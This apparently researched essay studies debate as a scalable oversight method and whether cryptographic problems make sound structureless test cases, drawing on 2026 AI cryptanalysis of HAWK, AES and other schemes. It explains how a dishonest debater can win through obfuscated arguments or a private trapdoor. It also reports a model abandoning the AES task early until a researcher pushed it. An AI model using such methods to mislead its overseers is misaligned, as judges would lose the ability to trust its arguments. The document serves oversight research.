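### The physics debates

For the other half, Barnes and Christiano relied on their experiments with people. Debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a screening test for attention and reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Barnes and Christiano thought that for every physics question they had been studying, they could construct a dishonest argument that was hard to distinguish from an honest one. In their published examples, checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw.

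The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano partly laid out two of them, and one had reached about thirty claims with less than half of it expanded. At the points where the judge would decide, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side, and the researchers thought this was probably too much to expect.

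They explain this length by noting that an expert may answer a physics question quickly by using concepts and instincts built up over many earlier problems. A layperson lacks these, so the expert has to replace each shortcut with a chain of small steps that the layperson can follow. Similarly, the structure that an AI system has learned from data could let it answer the question with little computation without helping it find the bad step in an argument that someone else has built along different lines. A task can therefore have plenty of learnable structure, as premise 3 of the poor-stand-in argument requires, and still leave its overseer searching for one bad step among many.

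If this is common, it greatly reduces what debate can do. Earlier theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time judge can then settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even when the full argument is exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with efficient debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to check in full using some randomness. The judge can also trust an argument so robust that only many separate flaws could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

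The physics evidence is suggestive but thin. One commenter was surprised that an expert could so often write a flawed argument that an equally good expert could not fault, and wondered whether this was peculiar to physics. The commenter also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, and the respondent said nobody had done so systematically. The commenter then suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument is of the suspicious kind. The respondent called this the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's suspicion may come from a feeling, developed over many physics problems, that one approach is messier than another, which is hard to defend to a layperson.

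Barnes later became more cautious. In 2025 she called it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments would not work for every false claim. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of debate's inventors, wrote in the same exchange that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. If so, the lack of obfuscated arguments in their results is weak evidence about how often such arguments occur.

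### Calling a bluff with a planted problem

One way to avoid hidden flaws is to make a debater write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies a debate in which one AI records all T steps of a computation in a form that people can judge. Its opponent points to a step it says is wrong, and a person checks that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest side needs computation on the order of T log T, even if its opponent uses far more.

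But T may be enormous. Suppose an AI can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which would take 1,000 steps to spell out for a person, so that a full record has a million steps. Alice could cut the total to 2,000 by writing only her own 1,000 steps and expanding the single one that Bob disputes, but this would let her assert answers that she does not have. If all 1,000 steps are questions that neither debater can answer, and only one of her answers is false, Bob must have every step expanded to be sure of catching it, which brings the total back to a million.

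Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, proposed that Bob could expose the bluff with a planted problem. In the factoring case, Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of x. Bob multiplies two new primes, p′ and q′, to get y, then asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate a question about y's factors. If the copy answers incorrectly, Bob can continue the debate on y, where he can prove his case with the primes he chose. If the copy answers correctly, he has to go back and dispute a step of the original argument.

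Like Professor Grouse, Bob can set a question that he could never have solved. The proposal needs two things:

1. Bob must be able to generate a question of the relevant type together with a trapdoor that lets him answer it.
2. Alice must be unable to tell these planted questions from the ones that come up naturally in debate.

If Bob draws his primes from a slightly wrong distribution, for example, Alice might notice and truthfully answer that she does not know. One commenter doubted that the test could work even with the right distribution, because a copy of Alice could always say "I don't know" about y, which would prove nothing about x. The respondent agreed that the test would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two questions, so that repeated failures on similar questions would count as evidence, and said that nobody yet knew how to formalize this.

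### Two hash problems

The 2024 post also shows that planting is impossible for some questions. Let h be a cryptographic hash function that maps 2n bits to n bits, and let h(x, w) be its output on x followed by w, each n bits long.

- **Fixed target.** Given a random x, find w such that h(x, w) equals a fixed string, such as n zeros. This is the kind of puzzle that cryptocurrency miners solve as proof of work.
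- **Free target.** Given a random x and a random n-bit string y, find w such that h(x, w) = y.

Grouse's recipe works for the free-target problem. Bob draws x and w at random and publishes x and y = h(x, w). The two published strings are related through w, but no efficient test can distinguish such a pair from two independent random strings. This holds even though every pair Bob makes this way has a solution, while about 37 percent of independent pairs have none if h behaves like a random function.

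Bob cannot do the same with a fixed target. He would need an x and a w that together hash to the required string, and finding even one such pair means solving the kind of problem he wanted to set. The two problems are about equally hard for a solver and differ only in what the setter can choose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that this difference matters because planting depends on freedom over the output. The setter of a planted 3SAT formula has a similar freedom in choosing which variables to negate, but with enough clauses those choices reveal the secret and the second condition fails.

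The post considers and rejects one general rule for guaranteeing plantable questions. Under this rule, if the questions in a debate are whether some w passes a check M on x, the opposite question, whether some w fails M, must come up nearly as often. Bob could then pick any x and w, run the check, and ask whichever question w answers, so he would always know a solution. But debaters who can handle the questions they care about would also have to handle the opposite questions, which can be intractable. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route of at most k steps between two points, but deciding whether it has a route of more than k steps between them that never visits a point twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

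For scientific arguments, the obstacle is more practical. Bob would have to invent a flawed physics argument, or a flawed synthesis of research papers, that Alice could not tell from one that arose naturally. Leike's warning that it is hard to make inserted flaws look natural applies here too. Cryptography supplies the most reliable planted questions, but they help expose a bluff only if the bluff was about a similar question.

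### All or nothing

A commenter on the 2024 post hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that a judge could recognize. Such an argument has to spread a small chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, but the commenter suspected that in many other cases people could tell that it is hard. For instance, a lie about what a foreign text means might soon contradict itself.

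The reply distinguished factoring from more ordinary searches for the best option. If Alice is asked for the best delivery route, she may stop at a good one, knowing that more work would probably find a better one. Her answer has a hidden flaw of a sort, but Bob can find it by working a little longer. The judge can give each side the larger budget in turn and see whether the answer changes. In factoring, there is an "extremely wide gap" between having nothing and having a factor, so Bob can put a thousand times more effort into guessing and usually still have nothing new to show the judge.

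According to the reply, the hope is to show that such wide gaps occur only where a protocol can exploit some extra structure. Nobody in the exchange proved this, and a variant of the fixed-target hash problem suggests that it is false in general if the structure has to allow planting. Let the target have 256 bits and w have 264. If h behaves like a random function, about 256 values of w will hit the target for a given x, and the chance that none does is about e^−256. Anyone can therefore be confident that the claim "no w hits the target" is false. But once a debater has split that claim into claims about small enough ranges of w, almost all of them are true, and nobody can find a false one or plant an answer in a similar problem.

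This variant is artificial, and a short counting argument refutes the false claim, as a short primality proof does in the RSA case. A useful version of the conjecture would therefore have to be about the problems that real debates produce. If those are mostly like the delivery route, cryptographic problems make oversight look much harder than it is, because a real overseer can expect to learn something from extra effort. If many have a wide gap, the resemblance is closer than the previous section suggested. The physics debates do not settle which is the case, because nobody measured how much faster people would have found the flaws with more effort.

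### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into q smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim on which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and a person judges the last one.

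The factoring example shows why this helps. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a composite number has no factor in any of ten ranges that together reach its square root. Bob knows from the fast test that the smaller prime lies in one of them, but he doesn't know which, so he gives the claim about each range a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know either, she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob will be off by ten percentage points. When she splits that range into ten more, he gives each new claim a 99 percent chance and is off by one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so obfuscation earns her very little.

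The protocol also gives rewards in each round. It compares the probability Bob earlier assigned to the disputed claim with the probability his new estimates imply, and Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted. The stakes grow each round, so if Bob lies about the main question and later switches to the truth, an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost.

An honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

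Their example is a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. Suppose there are six studies, four of them favorable. Overturning one favorable study leaves three out of six, which is no longer a majority. If the overturned study is picked at random from the four, each has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, while the majority is certain to be lost. The 100 percent chance of losing the majority is four times the 25 percent chance for each study, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 with 600 studies, because losing the majority would require overturning 100 of the 400 favorable ones, which is again 25 percent.

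By contrast, an argument may need every one of its ten steps. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 10 percent chance of error but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. With 600 steps, ρ would be 600.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth to which the argument breaks down.

**Completeness** concerns an honest Alice. If she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does. (The theorem allows a small fraction of questions on which these conditions fail.)

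**Soundness** concerns any Alice, including one whose argument is unstable and full of unanswerable claims. For each strategy she might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. An Alice who is right 60 percent of the time therefore gets at most 60 percent of the honest guarantee, plus η. It follows that if Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, then her best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly, provided the stability and answerability conditions hold on almost all of them.

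For this, Bob needs only probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth with her own abilities, so he does not have to know the truth himself. The proof starts with equal probabilities, looks for a way Alice could tell them from the true answers, corrects for it, and repeats until she has no noticeable advantage. The number of corrections is limited, so the resulting Bob is a fairly small program that calls on Alice's abilities.

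The proof has two serious drawbacks. First, the bound on the size of Bob's program contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five claims per round and about a billion for ten. Second, the procedure in the proof cannot be run, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes the exponential-time step as probably unavoidable and asks for natural assumptions that would remove it.

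The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each claim given the others. Three researchers who then joined as authors found the mistake and repaired the proof by using each claim's overall probability. The July 2026 version of the paper contains the correction.

### Honest proofs that look like bluffs

The protocol handles the dishonest range argument well, but it has trouble with an honest proof of ten steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that he does not know which, giving each step a 90 percent chance of being correct, the same probability he gave each of the ten ranges. He is only ten percentage points off on each step, so even an Alice who knows that every step is right gains little by saying so. For d = 3, the completeness guarantee is a payoff of 1/10,000 when ρ = 10, compared with 1/256 when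 ρ = 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that when the only available argument is unstable, their protocol rejects it whether its conclusion is true or false, because the protocol cannot tell the two cases apart. They regard this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that one should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements.

In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. She said the problem had always been to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated protects against obfuscation, but it also throws out the good arguments of that form. Jacob Pfau, also commenting, thought the result should still change many people's minds, since it shows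 that obfuscation threatens only the usefulness of debate and not its safety. Barnes was commenting on the paper before it was corrected, but the corrected version has the same limitation.

Her objection succeeds against the claim that prover-estimator debate removes the obfuscated arguments problem. It does not refute the narrower result that, under the theorem's assumptions, a dishonest debater gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find. This result is progress, because under the older rules a dishonest debater could win with such a flaw.

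How much usefulness is lost depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Independent evidence is one source of stability. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority of them is right 97.2 percent of the time. If all three rest on the same faulty data set, the majority is no more reliable than a single piece. Judges may not be able to tell these situations apart, and AISI lists this as a separate research problem. It also expects that most real arguments contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may first have to interpret a vague question, and a wrong interpretation undermines all the evidence that follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program such as Lean to check mathematical claims and debate to assess conclusions that rest on many noisy observations.

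The safety half also assumes that both debaters have the same abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the theory makes this assumption, and that a stronger or very different Alice might steer an argument in ways that Bob could not defend against. In the factoring example, if Alice chose the primes herself, she knows which range claim is false and can pick it even though Bob gives it a 90 percent probability. By following the factor down to the last round, she can earn far more than an honest prover's guaranteed payoff. Her knowledge of the primes is a trapdoor, and it defeats the protocol. The 2024 proposal instead gave Bob a trapdoor to make debate work.

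### Testing for the problem

The July 2026 version of the paper still describes the central empirical question as how to use these ideas in training experiments with language models. Barnes favors experiments that use well-trained, deeply engaged human judges and require very reliable answers rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline. Pfau has suggested a data set of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the answer is known and the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. Debaters would argue partly from a sense of what makes a proof natural, which is closer to research judgement than factoring is.

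A complementary test could use products of secret primes. An experimenter who planted the factors would know which range claim is false, and could measure whether a trained Bob spreads his doubt sensibly or Alice finds a way to exploit him. This would test soundness in the setting where flaws are hardest to find. It could not show how often honest arguments in science are too fragile for the protocol to accept, because the honest argument about a composite number is short.

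## The view that cryptographic problems only look structureless

People who hold either of the first two views accept that the cryptographic families are structureless for any solver an experimenter is likely to test, but people who hold a third view doubt this. Cryptographers trust a family when many capable people have looked for a shortcut and failed, but the same was true of many open problems in science just before somebody solved them. If "no shortcut" only ever means "no shortcut found yet", cryptographic problems differ only in degree from tasks that can be solved with an insight.

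The best evidence for this view comes from cryptanalysis, the study of code-breaking. Most of it dates from 2026, when AI systems began to find shortcuts that specialists had missed. The cryptanalysts were writing about security, so applying their results to AI oversight is an inference.

### Solving one instance and breaking a family

Factoring 52,961 by trial division takes almost fifty attempts. A method that Pierre de Fermat found in the seventeenth century does it in one. The square root of 52,961 is a little over 230. Rounding up to 231 and squaring gives 53,361. Subtracting 52,961 leaves 400, which is 20². The number is therefore 231² − 20², which equals (231 − 20) × (231 + 20), or 211 × 251.

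Fermat's method is fast when the two factors are close together. Random primes of the length used commercially almost never are, but the number field sieve builds on the same idea by looking for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Fermat's idea is an insight because it is compact and reduces the computation needed for many instances. Finding such an idea is research on a family of problems, whereas solving a particular instance with existing methods is search.

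AI systems did both in 2026, and news reports sometimes confused the two. In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the record to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. The computation solved a single instance, and another number of the same length would need its own long computation. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) judged that the 2,048-bit challenge number was still out of reach for ordinary computers.

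The distinction also explains why a confident prediction failed. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) states that language models cannot attack the mathematics of ciphers. It correctly observes that a program looking for a key by gradual improvement gets no signal, because every wrong key looks equally bad. But this applies only to the search for a single key, and by July models were attacking the mathematics by doing research on families, where partial progress is visible. An attack may work on a smaller key, or on a version of a cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling, and a researcher can then try to extend it. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method for AI agents, which first break a weakened version in practice and then try a version one step stronger.

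The "extremely wide gap" that worried debate researchers, in which a thousand times more effort still produces no visible progress, therefore applies to single instances. Research on a family of instances is often more like looking for a better delivery route, where more effort usually brings gradual improvement.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the research task. It has 191 tasks, most of them schemes that competed to become standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model reads a scheme's source code and submits an attack program, which the benchmark runs against fresh random secrets so that a lucky guess at one key doesn't count. Five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full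 strength. Some of these 142 had received little attention after early elimination, so there was little reason to call them structureless. Models may also have read about the known attacks during training, but the researchers' audit found that they often broke a scheme in a different way from the published attack.

### A symmetry in HAWK

The clearest case of a hidden shortcut concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include researchers from Leiden University and the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By July 2026, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was a third-round candidate for a NIST standard.

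HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Different sets of basic steps can describe the same grid. For example, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the ordinary square grid, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the setter publishes only the squared lengths of the second pair, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, the solver must recover steps of length 1 at right angles. Subtracting the second step from the first gives one of them, with squared length 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK's lattices have hundreds of dimensions or more, and nobody knows a fast method for those. The solver's task is a case of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which asks for the rotation that connects two descriptions of a lattice.

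A lattice can have symmetries, which are motions that carry every lattice point onto a lattice point, such as a quarter turn of the square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry, called a nontrivial automorphism, would permit an attack, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently for HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

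*Beyond LWE* (2026) traces the attack to the special number system in which HAWK does its arithmetic. If n is the number in the version's name, recovering a key now comes down to finding shortest vectors in lattices of dimension n/2 + 1, or 257 for HAWK-512. The expected costs fell as follows:

| Version | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 2²⁶, about 67 million times |
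| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁴², about 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁰⁶ |

Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size, which slightly overstates the improvement, since the exponents in these estimates fall by between 28 and 41 percent. The computation required still grows exponentially with n, and the two larger versions, which are the ones proposed for use, remain impractical to attack. HAWK-256 is now practical to attack. *AI model cracks encryption schemes* reports that the published program recovers a key in an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. Longer keys could restore the security, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records HAWK's withdrawal from the NIST process on July 29, a day after Anthropic published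 the attack.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly advised on project management. Two of the AI agents came across the central idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

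HAWK's history fits the third view well. In early 2026, a reviewer could reasonably have said that HAWK-256 had no shortcut much below 2⁶⁴, and an experimenter could have used it as a structureless family. A model with a budget of $100,000 then found a compact idea that reduces the computation needed to break every instance by a factor of millions. However, the attack exploits the extra algebra in HAWK's lattices, not the Lattice Isomorphism Problem as such, and *Beyond LWE* notes that it does not apply to the related scheme Falcon. The discovery is therefore stronger evidence about lattices with that algebra than about lattices in general.

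### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. AES scrambles data in 16-byte blocks by repeatedly applying the same set of steps, called a round. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how many their methods can attack, and the new attack works on seven.

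It improves on an earlier attack that used extra memory to save time. At one stage of that attack, the attacker had to try 256 values of an unknown and look each one up in a huge precomputed table. Claude devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other savings and made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. Like the HAWK attack, the new attack exploits something that stays the same when something else changes.

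The result has no practical use because the attacker must first persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, about 6 × 10³² bytes of data. Producing the result cost roughly $100,000 and required less human guidance than the work on HAWK.

At first, Claude would not seriously try. One early run ended with the message that on AES "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own setup to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, telling Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to a different cipher, and to keep aiming for hard findings. The Möbius Bridge followed three days later, and the attack was ready after about a billion tokens of output in total.

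Liu and colleagues observed the same behavior and called it "authority hallucination". A model reads about a published obstacle to an approach and abandons the approach, even though the obstacle may apply to only one version of it.

This habit affects how much an experimenter can learn from a failed attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the experimenter thinks a family is 50 percent likely to have a shortcut, and that a determined model would find an existing shortcut 80 percent of the time. If that model finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls to about 17 percent. If the model gives up early and would find the shortcut only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 49 percent. The same problem arises with human experts, who had good reason to think that more work on AES would be wasted, because such a belief discourages the work that would test it.

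### Checking an attack

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by generating a new key, running the program and seeing whether it returns that key. People had to check the AES attack by following the argument, because the attack can't be run. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

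A claim about a family can also be wrong. Besides overlooking real shortcuts, researchers can believe in ones that do not exist. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK: a Guessing Game* described a supposedly polynomial-time attack on HAWK, which would have been far worse for the scheme than Claude's attack. The estimate depended on four plausible but unproven assumptions, and nobody had implemented the method. Saarinen (2026) implemented it in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, found that its running time grows much faster than claimed, and traced the error to the fourth assumption.

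Researchers try to turn the second kind of checking into the first. Liu and colleagues ask their agents for an attack on a version weak enough to break on the available computers, because models working only on paper often miscount or overlook conditions. Anthropic had a similar experience with the cipher LEA. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ units of work. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic trusts this attack much more than the AES result, despite having found it later and studied it less.

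This is a reason for oversight research to treat cryptanalysis as two kinds of task. One is checking a proposed key, which is quick and certain. The other is judging an attack that would take too much computation to run, which means deciding whether a long argument about probabilities and running times holds, as the reviewer of a scientific paper must. Fluri and colleagues make the same division when they say that their automatic checks do not cover theoretical attacks. Finding a key can therefore be a poor stand-in for scientific work, while assessing a new attack can be a much better one.

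### Flaws around the hard problem

Many failures of cryptographic schemes occur in what the designers built around the underlying hard problem, rather than in the problem itself. Fluri and colleagues report that two models independently exploited a design weakness in SpoC, an encryption scheme, and recovered its full 128-bit key using the same two queries. One of the two models also found an attack on another scheme, KINDI, that exposed an error in its published security proof. In LIMA and DAGS, models exploited gaps that the specifications left for programmers to fill.

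Some of these flaws survive because so few people look for them. Olejnik describes a paper on a method for computing with encrypted data, submitted in May and published in a cryptography journal in August. Olejnik, who had not built a career in lattice theory, began examining it with AI that month, and the flaw came to light on the first day.

SIKE is a better-known example. It reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before attackers broke it in an hour on a laptop. Its secret was a map between elliptic curves, called an isogeny, and it published the map's effect on certain points. *Memetic Search for Supersingular Elliptic Curves over F_p* (2026) explains that the attackers used this extra information and did not solve the basic problem of finding isogenies.

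These cases only partly support the third view, because the core problem was not broken in SIKE and was not what failed in the others. But a solver faces the problem as published, including any extra information. Similarly, the planted 3SAT puzzles failed because the way the setter wrote the clauses revealed the secret. An experimenter who builds problems from a trusted assumption has to check what else the problem statement reveals, which matters for negative controls.

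The basic problems are not always safe either. *Smoothness of Shortest Isogenies to Frobenius Conjugates* (2026) studies an attack that Wesolowski published in 2026 on the hard problem underlying SQIsign, another isogeny scheme.

### The autumn of 2026

Results in older and more widely used families followed. In November, Google DeepMind reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA more efficient, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring keys; keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The Russian news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computation at 3.5 times and the number of requests needed for one forgery at four billion. These are real but modest improvements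 to an existing shortcut.

Google researchers also published AI-generated papers that set off rumors of a fast factoring method. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet of the hardware company Ledger explains that the papers prove how long the number field sieve, the best known shortcut for factoring, takes to run, but do not make it faster. Previously, estimates of its running time relied partly on unproven assumptions.

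On November 30 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the basis of the new encryption standards that should resist quantum computers. One of them describes a quantum attack on two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that read the results in advance, judged that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level. The panel called the attack "galactic", the usual term for methods that are better in theory but impractical. It found no advantage for ordinary computers, and no quantum advantage against simpler, less structured lattices. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Computers checked the proofs in Lean, but this doesn't show whether the formal statements match the papers,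 and Anthropic used AI models to compare them.

An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations leaves ML-KEM as useful to an experimenter today as it was before. The attack matters because the gain appeared in lattices with extra algebraic structure and not in the plainer ones. Anthropic says in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

Two days later, US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the National Security Agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately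 found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

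The statement is strong evidence that some trusted families had structure that specialists overlooked. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also suggests that such structure is not very rare or hard to find. Outsiders cannot tell how large the shortcuts are, but both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests they take the weaknesses seriously.

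The affected families are also unknown, but the proposed remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key systems such as RSA and leave ordinary ciphers and hash functions in place. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, is built entirely on hash functions, so a serious weakness in hash functions would probably have affected it. The weakness is therefore most likely in the older public-key mathematics, which includes factoring. An experimenter who uses products of two primes should allow for the possibility that a better factoring method exists and that a future model could rediscover it.

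### Which families best deserve the word "structureless"

This record fits an old difference in how cryptographers design systems. The designer of a cipher or a hash function may use any steps that are quick to perform. The only aim is to mix the input until no pattern remains, so the designer makes the result deliberately messy by combining operations that fit together badly and repeating them for many rounds.

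Designers of public-key systems have less freedom because they need an operation with a trapdoor. Cryptographers know of only a few mathematical objects that provide one, and all of them are highly structured, because the trapdoor depends on that structure. An attacker may find a way to exploit the same structure. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* adds that a large quantum computer could break most public-key encryption now in use.

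This and the events of 2026 suggest a ranking of cryptographic problems by how far the label "structureless" can be trusted. The ranking is an inference from the record, and neighboring rows could reasonably be swapped.

| Family | Reason for trust | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Random function imitated with coin tosses | A proof limits what any number of queries can achieve | None, if the experimenter runs it correctly |
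| Full-round, well-studied hash functions and ciphers | Messy by design, with decades of failed attacks | No proof, and AI has examined them closely only since 2026 |
| Learning with errors on plain lattices | The 2026 quantum attack gives no gain here | The equations are still algebraic |
| Structured lattices, as in ML-KEM | No gain for ordinary computers | A quantum attack exists, though a hopelessly expensive one |
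| Products of two primes | Long study, and predictable cost with known methods | A known shortcut, an efficient quantum method, and undisclosed weaknesses that may apply |
| Recent schemes with unusual algebra, such as HAWK | A few years of review | A large shortcut turned up in 60 hours |

A problem's age and the size of the instance matter as well as its structure. An obscure cipher may be as messy as AES and still have a flaw that nobody has looked for, as several ciphers in CryptanalysisBench did. A product of two 20-bit primes is easy for any computer to factor, wherever factoring sits in the table. A large enough product may be safe in an experiment even if a modest shortcut for factoring exists.

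### Full ciphers and hash functions have held

Defenders of the word "structureless" can reply that the 2026 results fall well short of the families at the top of the table. Claude sped up a seven-round attack on AES, but seven rounds was already the record in 2016. Anthropic's other reported cipher attacks reach only 13 of 24 rounds for LEA and 6 of 32 for Serpent. Claude improved existing attacks on SHA-1, a hash function older and weaker than SHA-256, by less than a factor of ten.

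Liu and colleagues went further with hash functions. Their agents produced thirteen practical results on weakened versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, and on hash functions built from AES. The model use cost under $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. One result solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years by finding two messages with the same 160-bit hash after six rounds, compared with the 24 rounds in SHA-3. Blind search for such a pair would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

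The remaining rounds count for a lot because the cost of an attack can rise very steeply. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks on AES cost about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. They also list attacks on other ciphers, some of which have much less room to spare:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Cost of the attack | Cost of trying every key |
|---|---|---|---|
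| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2⁶¹ | 2⁶⁴ |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 2⁶² | 2⁶⁴ |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2⁷⁹ | 2⁸⁰ |

The attack on Present covers all but two of the cipher's rounds, but it saves only about half the work of trying every key and needs nearly every possible input-output pair.

One can answer that people also trusted the hash function MD5 until Xiaoyun Wang, one of Liu's co-authors, and colleagues broke it in practice. They found collisions, which are pairs of inputs with the same hash. An attacker looking for a collision can choose both inputs, whereas the hash problems in the first section ask for an input that matches a given output, which is much harder. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions within seconds, but no practical method is known for reversing MD5.

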